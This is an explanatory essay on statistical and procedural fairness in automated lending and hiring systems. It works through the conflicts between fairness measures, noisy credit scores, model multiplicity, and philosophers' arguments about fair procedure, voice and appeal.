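Researchers who test automated systems mostly compare groups instead of applying these rules. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 80 applicants would repay, and in group B, 50 would. These proportions are the groups' base rates. In both groups, the software approves 90 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not.

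In group A, it therefore approves 76 people, of whom 72 will repay and 4 will default. In group B, it approves 55, of whom 45 will repay and 10 will default. The three measures that researchers discuss most lead to different conclusions about whether this system is fair.

| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approvals as a share of all applicants | 76% | 55% | No |
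| Equalised odds | Approvals among those who would repay, and among those who would not | 90% and 20% | 90% and 20% | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Share of approved applicants who repay | 94.7% | 81.8% | No |

A false positive here is an approval for someone who would default. The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who are approved, which is 4 out of 20 in group A and 10 out of 50 in group B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead defines it as a share of everyone with a positive prediction, which would give 5.3 per cent in group A and 18.2 per cent in group B. That figure is usually called the false discovery rate, and it equals 100 per cent minus the figure in the last row of the table. Much of this literature is about crime, where a "positive" is someone the software classes as dangerous, so a false positive harms the person rather than giving them an undeserved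 benefit, as it does here.

Demographic parity is the easiest of the three to check, because it needs no information about who would have repaid, but it is also the easiest to criticise. Hedden (2021) points out in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that software that predicted everyone's behaviour perfectly would violate demographic parity whenever base rates differed. Perfect software would approve 80 people in group A and 50 in group B. Approving 76 in each group would mean lending to at least 26 people in group B who would default.

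Lawyers still care about unequal approval rates because of disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. In 1978, US agencies adopted a rough guideline for hiring, under which they would generally treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In the example the ratio is 55 ÷ 76, or 72 per cent, so the system would fail this test if the lender adopted it. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that the guideline is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and is a crude test that often flags the wrong practices and misses others.

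If an employer hires four of five men and three of five women, the ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 75 per cent, and one person accounts for the whole difference. If a large employer hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 82 per cent and the employer passes, although 900 fewer women have jobs. Perfectly accurate software would fail in the lending example, with a ratio of 62.5 per cent. A low ratio is therefore a reason to ask for a justification, but it is not enough to tell biased software from accurate software in an unequal society.

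### Why unequal base rates force a conflict

The system in the example meets equalised odds and fails predictive parity, and no amount of care by its designers would have changed that. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *t* the share approved among those who would repay, and *f* the share approved among those who would default. Then, among the people the lender approves,

number who repay ÷ number who default = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [*t* ÷ *f*]

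The ratio of good to bad loans among those approved is (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) × (*t* ÷ *f*), where *p* is the share of applicants who would repay, *t* is the share of those reliable applicants who are approved, and *f* is the share of applicants who would default but are approved. The ratio is (80 ÷ 20) × (90 ÷ 20) = 18 in group A and (50 ÷ 50) × (90 ÷ 20) = 4.5 in group B. Equalised odds makes *t* ÷ *f* the same in both groups, and predictive parity makes the ratio of good to bad loans the same. Both can hold only if *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is also the same, which means equal base rates, unless the lender never approves anyone who would default (*f* = 0) or never approves a reliable borrower (*t* = 0).

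Suppose the lender wants predictive parity and still wants to approve 90 per cent of reliable applicants in group B. It then needs 18 good loans for every bad one in that group, so 0.9 ÷ *f* must equal 18, and *f* must fall from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. The lender would approve 45 people who repay and, on average, 2.5 who default. A higher cut-off for group B would not achieve this, because it would also exclude some of the 45. The software would have to approve defaulters in group B at a quarter of the rate it does in group A. The approval ratio would fall to 62.5 per cent, further below the guideline than before.

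The lender could also reach predictive parity by making the software worse for group A. If the lender approved 16 of the 20 defaulters in group A instead of 4, 81.8 per cent of approved applicants in both groups would repay, but nobody in group B would be better off.

Computer scientists proved general versions of this result after a 2016 dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not arrested again, the program had classed Black people as high-risk almost twice as often as white people. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct, but they used different measures of fairness. Alexandra Chouldechova proved that these measures generally conflict for yes-or-no predictions. *Inherent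 Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar conflict for scores, and showed that even approximately meeting all its fairness conditions requires data close to one of the special cases.

### Does fairness require any of these measures?

Some philosophers think the conflict is less alarming than it looks, because most of the measures are not requirements of fairness. Hedden argues for this with an example in which each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into one of two rooms. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75 per cent chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5 per cent chance. In room B, 10 people have 60 per cent coins and 10 have 40 per cent coins. Someone reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50 per cent.

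If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. The base rates are therefore equal, but the results still differ.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of heads that are right | 75% | 60% |
| People with tails for whom the prediction was heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| People with heads for whom the prediction was tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
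| Predictions of heads, out of 20 | 12 | 10 |

Nobody in room B has been treated unfairly for being in room B, since the predictions used only the labels, and no better method exists. Yet the method violates demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity, so Hedden concludes that fairness requires none of them. Of the eleven measures he considers, calibration is the only one his argument does not rule out. It means that among people with a score of, say, 70 per cent, 70 per cent turn out positive in every group. Calibration compares groups at each score separately, whereas predictive parity pools everyone above the cut-off and can therefore fail just because one group has more people far above it.

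Hedden admits that rooms are nothing like races, since they have no history of oppression and don't affect how coins land. But he needs only one case in which a fair method violates a measure to show that fairness doesn't require satisfying that measure, and he seems to have found one. He allows that a violation can still be evidence of unfairness.

Hedden's positive case for calibration is weaker. He argues that if the same score meant a 70 per cent chance of repayment for men and 50 per cent for women, the lender would be treating people differently because of their sex. But a very crude system can be calibrated. In the lending example, a lender could accurately score everyone in group A at 80 per cent and everyone in group B at 50 per cent, based on each group's repayment rate. With a cut-off of 60 per cent, it would approve all of group A and none of group B. Hedden accepts that calibration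 is probably not sufficient for fairness, and suggests that software might also have to ignore group membership. If group membership were the only informative data, the two requirements would conflict, and he would be inclined to keep calibration and let the software use group membership.

Two objections go further. Lily Hu argues that unless a score is perfectly accurate, one calibrated for men and women will be miscalibrated for some other groups the same people belong to, so it never means the same thing for everybody. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. An interview may well be a better guide to some groups of applicants than to others, and few people would call it unfair for that reason alone.

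In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that predictive accuracy bears on what a decision-maker should believe about someone, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. She imagines a professor whose exam measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. We can't tell whether the men have a complaint until we know whether the errors give them better or worse marks than they deserve.

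The lending example supports her argument. Predictive parity fails because approvals are less reliable in group B, but this means that the lender makes more bad loans there, which hardly looks like prejudice against the group. The refusals don't look like prejudice against group B either, since a third of the people refused in group A would have repaid (8 of 24), compared with a ninth in group B (5 of 45).

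Hellman recommends comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. A lender that would rather make a bad loan than turn away a good customer should have the same preference in every group. In the original example, the ratio is 20 per cent to 10 per cent in both groups. If the lender achieved predictive parity by cutting group B's false positive rate to 5 per cent, the ratio there would become 5 to 10. The lender would then appear to prefer making a bad loan to turning away a good customer in group A, and the reverse in group B.

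A difference in the ratio can mislead, as Hellman acknowledges, because the ratio also depends on how risk is distributed in each group. She treats a difference as grounds for suspicion that should lead people to check whether the data are accurate and whether the decision compounds an earlier injustice. Arrest records, for example, reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes. If group B's members earn less because they went to worse schools, a lender that refuses them for low income extends the harm done by the schools to another part of their lives. That gives the lender a reason to hesitate even if every figure is correct, though Hellman does not claim that it always outweighs the lender's other reasons.

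### One procedural test, or a wider view?

Hinsch tries to remove the conflict by giving two kinds of fairness separate roles. In his view, the only statistical test of procedural fairness is whether predictions are equally reliable across groups. He rejects equalised odds as a test because it starts from who would in fact repay, which nobody knows when the lender decides. A lender that wants to know the risk of wronging the people it refuses should use everything it knows, including the fact that it refused them, to estimate how many would have repaid. He also worries that if regulators accept both measures as equally good, companies will go "fairness shopping" and choose whichever is cheaper. Hinsch once defended equalised odds himself, and says that he was mistaken.

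Unequal outcomes must then meet two requirements of distributive justice. The burden on each person must be proportionate to what the lender or employer gains from the system, with special attention to the people a refusal would harm most. The burdens must also be compatible with a just distribution across society. A hiring system could pass the procedural test and still be objectionable because it leaves women with few of the senior posts whose holders make decisions that affect everyone.

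The separation is helpful because it lets Ana's lender say that its score is accurate without implying that the resulting distribution of credit is just. The single procedural test is much harder to accept. In Hedden's two rooms, a prediction of heads is right 75 per cent of the time in one and 60 per cent in the other, so Hinsch would have to call an impeccable method discriminatory or tolerate a 15-point gap. His argument also seems to establish which probability a lender should believe, but Hellman argues that this doesn't settle how the lender should treat people.

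Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that it is a mistake to look only at the moment of decision. The conflict between fairness measures arises because one group has more of the attribute that counts against people, and it matters because the decision disadvantages them for it. Reformers can therefore work on the causes of the difference or on what happens to people who are turned down. Green's cases are bail and college admissions. In lending, the first kind of reform might be steadier wages in group B, and the second might be a public scheme that lends vans to people whom banks refuse. Narayanan (2025) reaches a similar position in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, observing that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best an unclear connection with what happens to people.

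The lending example supports them, because the software meets equalised odds exactly and the lender still approves 21 fewer people per 100 applicants in group B, entirely because base rates differ. But as long as base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a lender has to accept some inequality in errors or in reliability, and Green's reforms mainly reduce how much that inequality matters. Arif Khan and colleagues don't find this surprising, because measures that reward present qualifications express different values from measures that try to share out opportunities. They think a bank has reason to lean towards rewarding qualifications, since it has to stay solvent.

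Neither the gap between 76 approvals and 55 nor the calibrated scores are enough to show whether the lender has been fair. That depends largely on whether group B's applicants really are riskier or the lender just knows less about them.

### What thin files do to a credit score

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used credit records for 50 million people to test how well a widely used credit score, taken when people applied for an American mortgage, predicted later default. Lenders don't normally learn whether the people they refuse would have repaid, so Blattner and Nelson looked at how those people handled other debts, such as car loans.

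The score predicted default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants. The probability that it ranked a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who pays was 7 to 9 per cent lower for these applicants, and the share of variation in default that it explained was 16 to 18 per cent lower.

Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores were less accurate for disadvantaged applicants mainly because of the data in their files. These applicants more often had "thin" files, with few loans or a short history, and such differences explained about half of the gap in accuracy. The gap did not narrow much when Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, gave minority borrowers more weight, or tried advanced machine learning with hundreds of variables, so a model built around the majority does not seem to be the main cause. Hellman had suggested that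 software could become more accurate, and so fairer, if it could use race and sex to decide which other facts to rely on. For credit scores, at least, the gain from including such information seems to be small.

A noisy score can do harm without being biased against anyone. If Ana's credit file contains little information, a lender's best estimate of her risk will be close to the average for people with equally thin files, and she can't stand out even if she is a careful borrower. The philosopher David Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". It also shows that calibration is an incomplete test of fairness, because an estimate that hardly differs from the group average can be perfectly calibrated.

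Blattner and Nelson modeled a lender's decisions to find out how much the noise mattered. To estimate how risky the borrowers at the margin are, they used the fact that banks lend more generously just before regulators examine their record of serving local communities. They estimated that the random error in minority applicants' scores varied 2.2 times as widely as in other applicants' scores. Making the scores equally precise would reduce the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people who were already worth lending to. These estimates cover one market, and the model assumes bell-shaped distributions and leaves out interest rates, but they suggest that a large part of the gap reflects what lenders don't know about applicants. This lack of information tends to persist, because applicants who are refused credit end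 up with thinner credit files.

Human loan officers were not necessarily fairer. Hellman cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, in which Black and Latino home-loan customers paid higher interest rates than white or Asian customers, whether the lender processed the loan online or in person. Blattner and Nelson mention work suggesting that more flexible statistical methods can lower approval rates for disadvantaged groups. Software may remove a loan officer's prejudice, but inequalities in credit files, incomes and prices can remain.

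### What an audit of a hiring system can detect

Employers know even less than lenders about the people they turn away. A refused borrower usually has other debts that a researcher can follow, but an employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. An auditor can compare how often the software shortlists men and women, and how well the people hired turned out. To test for equalised odds, the auditor would also have to guess how everyone else would have performed. This may be one reason the four-fifths guideline, which compares only selection rates, remains popular despite being crude.

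An auditor can instead submit the same CV twice with only the name changed, which works for any system that ranks CVs, including a language model. If the ranking drops when "James" becomes "Fatima", no difference in qualifications can explain the drop. An unchanged ranking is less informative. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann describe software that predicts success as a programmer and favours people with mathematics degrees. It never receives the applicant's sex, so changing the name would change nothing. But teachers and families steer boys towards mathematics and girls away from it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is part of what it is to be a man or a woman in that society, so the software does respond to sex. Others think that sex can be separated from its typical signals. On either view, the name test cannot settle whether the employer should have counted the degree, because both CVs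 list the same one.

The accuracy of the prediction may also differ between groups. Hinsch cites evidence that tests of cognitive ability often predict women's performance at work less well than men's. Some selection also happens before anyone applies. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker studied an advertisement for careers in science and technology designed to reach men and women equally. More men saw it, apparently because other advertisers had bid more to reach women. An audit of CVs would miss this disparity because women who never saw the advertisement did not send a CV.

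### When every lender gives the same answer

All these measures describe one system at a time. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out, think an important problem appears only when we look at several systems together. Suppose that a bank refuses the reliable Jamila because of the accident in its data. They hold that if the accident has nothing to do with race or any other sensitive attribute, its arbitrariness alone is not a moral concern, and she can apply elsewhere. But if every lender uses the same software, she can't borrow at all. On their account, the wrong is her exclusion from an important opportunity, and the inaccuracy is only its cause. Different products can have the same effect if their makers trained them on the same flawed data.

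Suppose that Jamila would repay a loan and applies to five lenders, each of which wrongly refuses 10 per cent of the people who would repay, as in the earlier example. The chance that all five refuse her is 1 in 100,000 (0.1^5) if their mistakes are independent, but 1 in 10 if they share one system. An audit of any single lender would give the same results in both cases. Even if every group had identical error rates, the same people could be wrongly refused by every lender.

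Hinsch also sees a crucial difference in hiring between rejection in some places and rejection "nearly everywhere". He goes further than Creel and Hellman, and doubts that one employer's refusal to hire women is discrimination if other employers don't share the attitude. That seems too strong. A woman turned away has a complaint about how the employer treated her, even if she finds a better job the next day. Hinsch grants that the refusal is unfair and disrespectful, so the disagreement may be partly about the word "discrimination".

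When lenders use different systems, more people who would default can get loans. Each system in the example approves 20 per cent of these people. With one shared system, the other 80 per cent can't borrow from anyone. With five independent systems, about 67 per cent of those who would default will be approved by at least one lender, and some will end up with debts they can't pay. A regulator who wanted to protect people like Jamila would have to decide how many of those defaults to accept.

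More variety in lenders' software might not help Ana. The stranger's debt is on her credit file, so five lenders with five different programs could all refuse her.

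## Can an automated procedure be a fair procedure?

The stranger's debt on Ana's file is a fault in how the lender reached its decision, and it would be a fault even if the lender had approved her. Researchers usually look for such faults with Leventhal's six rules. He was thinking of people who share out rewards, so the rules need some translation before they apply to a credit score or a program that screens CVs. The definitions below adapt those of Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues (2021), in *Do the Ends Justify the Means?*

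| Rule | What it asks of any procedure | What it asks of a credit score or CV screener |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It works the same way for everyone and over time | Applicants with the same relevant facts get the same result, this month and next |
| Bias suppression | It is impartial and prevents favouritism | Neither the firm's private interests nor old prejudices shape the score |
| Accuracy | It uses valid, high-quality information | The file is true, and the score predicts what it is supposed to predict |
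| Correctability | It lets people challenge and reverse flawed decisions | A wrongly refused applicant can get the refusal overturned |
| Representativeness | It considers the needs and concerns of everyone affected | Applicants' concerns influence what counts, as well as the firm's |
| Ethicality | It upholds moral standards | The firm does not spy or deceive to get its data |

### What usually goes wrong

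Software has no prejudices of its own, but its developers choose the past decisions it learns from. Amazon built a program to screen job applications and trained it on CVs the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. As Morse and colleagues recount, the program marked down people who had attended women's colleges or belonged to women's clubs, and Amazon abandoned it.

The most common safeguard is to remove sex, race and similar attributes from the data. This often fails because other data carry the same information. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, give the example of local temperature. American lenders once refused to lend in Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Those neighbourhoods now have more paving and fewer trees than others, so they are hotter, and a model that used temperature to predict default could reproduce the old lending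 pattern. Removing an attribute can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Hinsch points out that women cause fewer road accidents on average than men but pay the same for insurance when insurers ignore sex. A firm that wants to suppress bias therefore has to check its results by group, and it needs the removed attributes to do so.

Accuracy depends on the facts in the file as well as on the model. In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission reported on 1,001 consumers who had checked their files at the three national credit bureaus. About one in five had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute. About one in twenty of all the participants moved to a better risk category because a correction raised their score. A scoring model can predict well on average while using false information about Ana, because most files are accurate enough.

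The word "accuracy" can mislead when applied to a CV screener. Morse and colleagues describe a hiring model whose prediction counts as correct if it matches the employer's decision to hire or reject the candidate. An accuracy of 90 per cent then means that the model agrees with past recruiters nine times out of ten, which doesn't show whether those recruiters chose well.

Hinsch adds that the risk of error should not be unreasonably high for anyone, a requirement that involves no comparison between groups. A scoring system that wrongly refused 40 per cent of reliable applicants in every group would not discriminate between the groups, but it would still be an unfair procedure.

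The obstacle to software meeting the rule of representativeness is commercial, not technical, since lenders and employers buy the software and applicants don't. A scoring company could ask people with thin credit files what would show their reliability, and they would probably mention rent and phone bills. Morse and colleagues suggest that demographic parity does well on this rule because it guarantees every group the same rate of success. They seem to confuse having one's concerns considered with getting a share of the result, since a firm could equalise its approval rates without finding out what any applicant thought should count.

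Leventhal's examples of unethical procedures included deception, bribery and spying. A lender could buy Ana's location history, and an employer could search Ben's social media for signs of poor health. Software can satisfy the rule by not using such data, but extra data may improve the predictions and cost little to collect. Morse and colleagues discuss how a firm can signal its ethical intentions by explaining the fairness measure it uses. This may improve applicants' opinion of the firm, but it doesn't make the data collection more ethical.

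Morse and colleagues rate all five of the fairness measures they examine as low on correctability, which depends mostly on what people and institutions do after the software produces its result.

### Is software more consistent than people?

Software is supposed to do better than people on the rule of consistency. SIOP's *Justice Lecture Notes 4* (2024), teaching material from the American society of industrial and organisational psychologists, describes a woman at a temp agency who gives a job to her niece or nephew over a better-qualified friend. A program would not change its criteria for a relative. Starke and colleagues add that algorithms don't grow tired or inattentive. Morse and colleagues rate every fairness measure they consider as high on consistency, because automated procedures are nearly always more consistent than human ones.

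These claims go back decades. Robert, Pierce and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations*, quote a 1993 paper that promised "more consistent decision making", and call such claims misguided because AI systems absorb human biases. That is a good objection to the idea that software is impartial, but not to the idea that it is consistent, since a biased program can be perfectly consistent and may apply its bias more reliably than any recruiter would.

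The claim is correct for one fixed program that receives the same data twice and uses no randomness. Real procedures differ from this. Leventhal's consistency rule requires equal treatment over time as well as across people, and a lender that retrains its model every quarter may reject Ana's application in March and accept the same application in April. A human lender's policy changes too, but usually for a reason it could give, such as rising losses. If an employer uses a language model to rank CVs, the ranking may change if someone runs the program again or puts the CVs in a different order. Ben's result might also depend on whether the software can read his CV's layout correctly.

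People can also reintroduce inconsistency when they act on a score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports research by Alex Albright on American judges who received bail recommendations based on risk scores. The judges were more likely to override the recommendation and demand cash bail when the defendant was Black. Defendants therefore went through an inconsistent procedure, even if the scores themselves were consistent.

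### Equally accurate models that disagree

Randomness in how developers build a model raises a deeper doubt about consistency. Developers usually split past records at random into training and test sets, and many methods also start from random settings. Different random choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which researchers call model multiplicity.

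In the same pool of 1,000 loan applicants, 800 would repay. The lender's software approves 700 of them and 50 of the 200 who would default, so it is wrong about 150 people. Suppose the developer retrains it with a different random split of the data, and the new version also approves 700 applicants who would repay and 50 who would default, but not all the same people.

| | Approved only by the old version | Approved only by the new version |
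|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 40 | 40 |
| Would default | 20 | 20 |

The two versions have the same accuracy, approval rate and error rates, yet their decisions differ for 120 people. Ana could be one of the 40 reliable applicants whom only the new version approves. In that case, the old version's refusal depended on how other people's records were randomly split.

There is a simple limit on such disagreement. When two yes-or-no models disagree about someone, exactly one of them is wrong. Hence

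share of people they disagree about = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*b*

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates and *b* is the share of people about whom both are wrong. In the example this is 15 + 15 − (2 × 9) = 12 per cent. The disagreement could never exceed 30 per cent, the sum of the two error rates, and it has to shrink as the models improve.

Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured the effect in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), using data on American defendants from the COMPAS dispute. They found the most accurate model of a simple type, then searched for rivals that were at most 1 per cent less accurate. One rival gave a different prediction for over 17 per cent of the defendants, and for 44 per cent of them at least one rival did. Reoffending is hard to predict, which leaves a lot of room for models to differ, and the search was for the rivals that differed most,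 so a lender that simply retrained its model would probably see fewer changes. Even so, models with nearly equal accuracy can lead to very different treatment of individuals.

Scholars disagree about whether this is unfair. Creel and Hellman object only when the arbitrariness excludes people everywhere. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think arbitrary decisions are always wrong to some degree, even when private firms make them, although other considerations can outweigh the wrong. One of their reasons is that people form legitimate expectations about how rules will apply to them.

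A lottery is arbitrary too, but it can be fair because each ticket has a known chance and nobody takes losing as a judgement on the loser. A lender that refuses Ana as too great a risk is judging her, and its evidence doesn't support that judgement if half of the equally good models would have approved her. This complaint holds even if she can get a loan elsewhere, though being unable to borrow at all would be a much more serious one.

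Lenders can remove most of the effect of any one random split, at little expense, by training many versions of the model and averaging their results. Averaging does not help with choices that all the versions share, such as which records to use. Lenders can also treat disagreement between versions as a sign that the applicant's file contains too little information, and look for more before deciding.

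Multiplicity can also be useful. Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas argued in 2022 that a firm with several equally accurate models can choose the one that disadvantages some group least. If an equally accurate model would produce a smaller gap in approval rates, the firm can't defend the larger one by claiming that accuracy required it.

### Treating like cases alike

The rule of consistency rests on an old principle that justice treats like cases alike. Applying the principle requires deciding which cases are alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it can support either side in the COMPAS dispute, depending on whether people are alike because they will behave the same way or because they have the same score. Fairness sometimes even seems to require ignoring a real difference. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gives the example of airport security, which screens everyone's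 bags although some passengers are far less likely than others to carry a weapon.

In 2012 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors gave the principle a mathematical form. For a yes-or-no decision, it requires of any two applicants *x* and *y* that

difference between their chances of approval ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

where *d* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how different they are for the purpose at hand. Suppose that a gap of 100 points in credit score counts as a distance of 1. Ana, with her corrected score of 595, is then 0.05 away from someone with 600, so their chances may differ by at most 5 percentage points. A cut-off at 600 gives Ana no chance and the other applicant certainty, which breaks the rule. The lender could comply by raising the chance of approval steadily from zero at 550 to certainty at 650, and Ana would have a 45 per cent chance. Whether that would be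 fairer depends on whether the score is the right measure of distance, which the formula cannot settle.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that it is the wrong measure in an unjust society. They imagine four people applying to an American mortgage lender whose software predicts default very accurately, doesn't use race or sex, and gives the same answer to everyone with the same risk.

- A is a single mother. She could not find affordable childcare near her home or work, so she has gaps in her employment, and she earned less than men when she did work.
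- B and C are a couple in a formerly redlined district with underfunded schools and a polluting motorway.
- D presents a credit risk too, but unjust social conditions have not disadvantaged D, or not to the same degree.

The software treats the four applications as equivalent and will probably refuse them all. Its predictions may be correct. Unjust conditions affect both the data in the applications and the real chance of default, so the model will stay accurate for as long as the injustice lasts.

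1. A just procedure treats like cases alike and different cases differently.
2. If injustice helped to make someone a credit risk, that is a morally relevant difference from someone who is a risk for other reasons.
3. Software that looks only at predicted risk ignores this difference and treats A, B and C like D.
4. The procedure is therefore unjust, whatever one thinks of the resulting distribution of loans.

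Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want lenders to gather information about such injustice instead of hiding it, and to deliberate before acting on a score. In their view, a loan officer who is reasonably certain that injustice has disadvantaged one of two similar applicants should offer that person a more lenient rate. An officer who is unsure should give that person the benefit of the doubt while finding out more.

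The best reply is that this is a complaint about outcomes. The argument depends on step 2, which does not follow from the principle of treating like cases alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach agree that the principle needs further standards to determine what counts as alike. They add the standard that institutions should reduce structural injustice, which is a view about how benefits and burdens should be distributed. If the lender replaced its software with a committee that learned everything about A's childcare, discussed it for an hour, and refused her because she would probably default, their objection would remain, even though the procedure would be much more attentive. In Hinsch's framework, the objection would belong under distributive justice.

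Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach anticipate something like this. They allow that a sceptic could accept all their practical conclusions but deny that procedural justice supports them. They keep the term "procedural justice" because they define a procedure as the whole sequence of decisions, including what people do with the score. But this broad definition doesn't show that A's complaint is about the sequence rather than its result.

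Whether the complaint is procedural or distributive affects the remedy. If the lender's procedure is at fault, the lender should change it and bear the cost. If the complaint is about how society distributes credit and childcare, a public guarantee for A's mortgage might be better, and would not make one lender pay for an injustice that many others caused. A more lenient rate might help A repay, but could also leave her with a debt she can't manage.

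The reply does not answer a smaller procedural complaint. Employment gaps caused by a lack of childcare may stop when a nursery opens or the child starts school, whereas gaps with another cause may continue. A model that records only the gaps omits this difference, which is relevant to repayment. A can object to this under Leventhal's rule of accuracy without relying on any theory of just distribution.

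### Fair inputs and fair reasoning

Computer scientists have a narrower notion of procedural fairness, which looks only at the choice of inputs. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018) proposed an influential early version in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. They asked people whether it was fair to use each input, and scored a model by the share who approved of every input it used. They also asked whether people would still approve of an input if it made the predictions more accurate, or if it increased the disparity between groups.

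Suppose that 90 of 100 people think it fair for Ben's employer to consider experience, and 65 of those 90 also think it fair to consider career gaps. A model that uses only experience scores 90 per cent, and adding career gaps lowers the score to 65 per cent. Adding an input can never raise the score. In two datasets, Grgić-Hlača and her colleagues found that choosing inputs by this score did little harm to the fairness of outcomes but always reduced accuracy somewhat.

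The method brings public opinion into a choice that developers would otherwise make alone, which partly achieves representativeness. It has two weaknesses as a test of fair procedure. A majority can approve of an unfair input, especially if the input harms a minority. People also judge inputs one by one, whereas a model combines them, so inputs that everyone finds innocent may together reveal an applicant's race.

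Later measures examine what the model does with its inputs. In *Explanation Difference*, Germino, Zhao and colleagues warn that a model adjusted to give groups equal outcomes may judge them by different criteria. For example, a screener could satisfy demographic parity by shortlisting 20 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, but rank the men mainly by experience and the women mainly by the absence of career gaps. This would encourage men to gain experience and women to avoid taking leave, which is the kind of incentive that worries Germino and colleagues.

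To detect this, researchers estimate how much each input contributed to each person's score. In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), Ziming Wang, Changwu Huang and Xin Yao pair similar people from two groups and test whether the contributions follow the same pattern in both. If experience typically adds ten points for men and two for otherwise similar women, the model fails the test. The estimates are approximate, and different estimation methods can give different results for the same model.

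A model can pass this test by treating everyone equally badly. A screener that marks down every career gap by the same amount applies the same reasoning to men and women, even if the gaps are irrelevant to the job and more common among the women. Neither kind of measure would reveal that Ana's file contains a stranger's debt, because both are calculated on the assumption that the data are correct. They also don't measure whether the rules stay the same over time, whether the firm obtained the data honestly, or whether anyone can get a mistake corrected.

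### Does the test have anything to do with the job?

None of these technical measures covers Ben's complaint that his career gap is irrelevant to the job, but that complaint is central to an older set of rules. In 1993 the psychologist Stephen Gilliland adapted research on organisational justice to hiring and listed ten rules for a fair selection procedure.

| Concern | Rules |
|---|---|
| The test itself | Job-relatedness, opportunity to perform, opportunity for reconsideration, consistency |
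| Explanation | Feedback, information about the process, honesty |
| Treatment | The recruiter's manner, two-way communication, proper questions |

Gilliland expected job-relatedness to influence applicants' perceptions of fairness most. A test satisfies this rule if it appears to measure something the job requires or to predict performance. He defined the rule by appearance because he was explaining what applicants perceive as fair. An employer who wants to know whether the test is fair must also ask whether it actually does either.

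Ben's career gap shows that a factor can be job-related in one way but not the other. Suppose the employer's records show that supervisors with career gaps have, on average, resigned sooner. The gap then has some predictive value. But if Ben spent the year nursing his father, the gap is not a lack of skill, and it may not indicate how long he would stay. The employer might reply that a long absence can leave a supervisor ignorant of current safety rules. That concern is relevant, and the employer could test it directly by asking Ben about the rules. Using the gap as a substitute is cheaper for the employer, but its errors harm applicants who have kept up with the rules.

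If a screener imitates past recruiters, its rankings are only as job-related as their choices were. If the recruiters disliked career gaps for no good reason, the software will mark Ben down for his. To show that the rankings are job-related, the employer would need evidence about the work itself, such as how well the supervisors it hired have run their shifts.

Under the opportunity-to-perform rule, applicants should be able to show what they can do. A CV lists Ben's past jobs but gives him little chance to show that he can plan a shift or settle a quarrel between two drivers. A short exercise based on a real shift would give him a better chance, and software makes it practical to set and mark one for hundreds of applicants instead of a shortlist of ten. The employer would still have to check that high marks predict good work and that applicants with disabilities can use the test. The exercise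 would take Ben another evening, but he could no longer be ranked below someone else just because of a year missing from his CV.

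## Does fairness require a say, an appeal or a human decision-maker?

Even if the exercise were perfectly job-related, Ben might want more from the employer. He might want a chance to explain his year away before the software ranks him, which is called voice. He might want someone to reconsider a rejection, which is called contestability and usually takes the form of an appeal. Or he might want a person to make the initial decision. An employer can offer any of these without the others. It could put a box for explanations on the form and have a language model read them, so that Ben has a say without a person making the decision. Or a recruiter could reject his CV after a glance, without giving him a chance to explain.

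### Two reasons to want a say

Thibaut and Walker, whose research on disputes began the study of fair procedures, distinguished control over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears (process control) from control over the verdict (decision control). In an English or American trial, the parties have a good deal of process control because they present their own cases, while the judge or jury has decision control. Ana has almost no control of either kind. The form fixes the questions, and most of what determines her score comes from a credit file that other people wrote.

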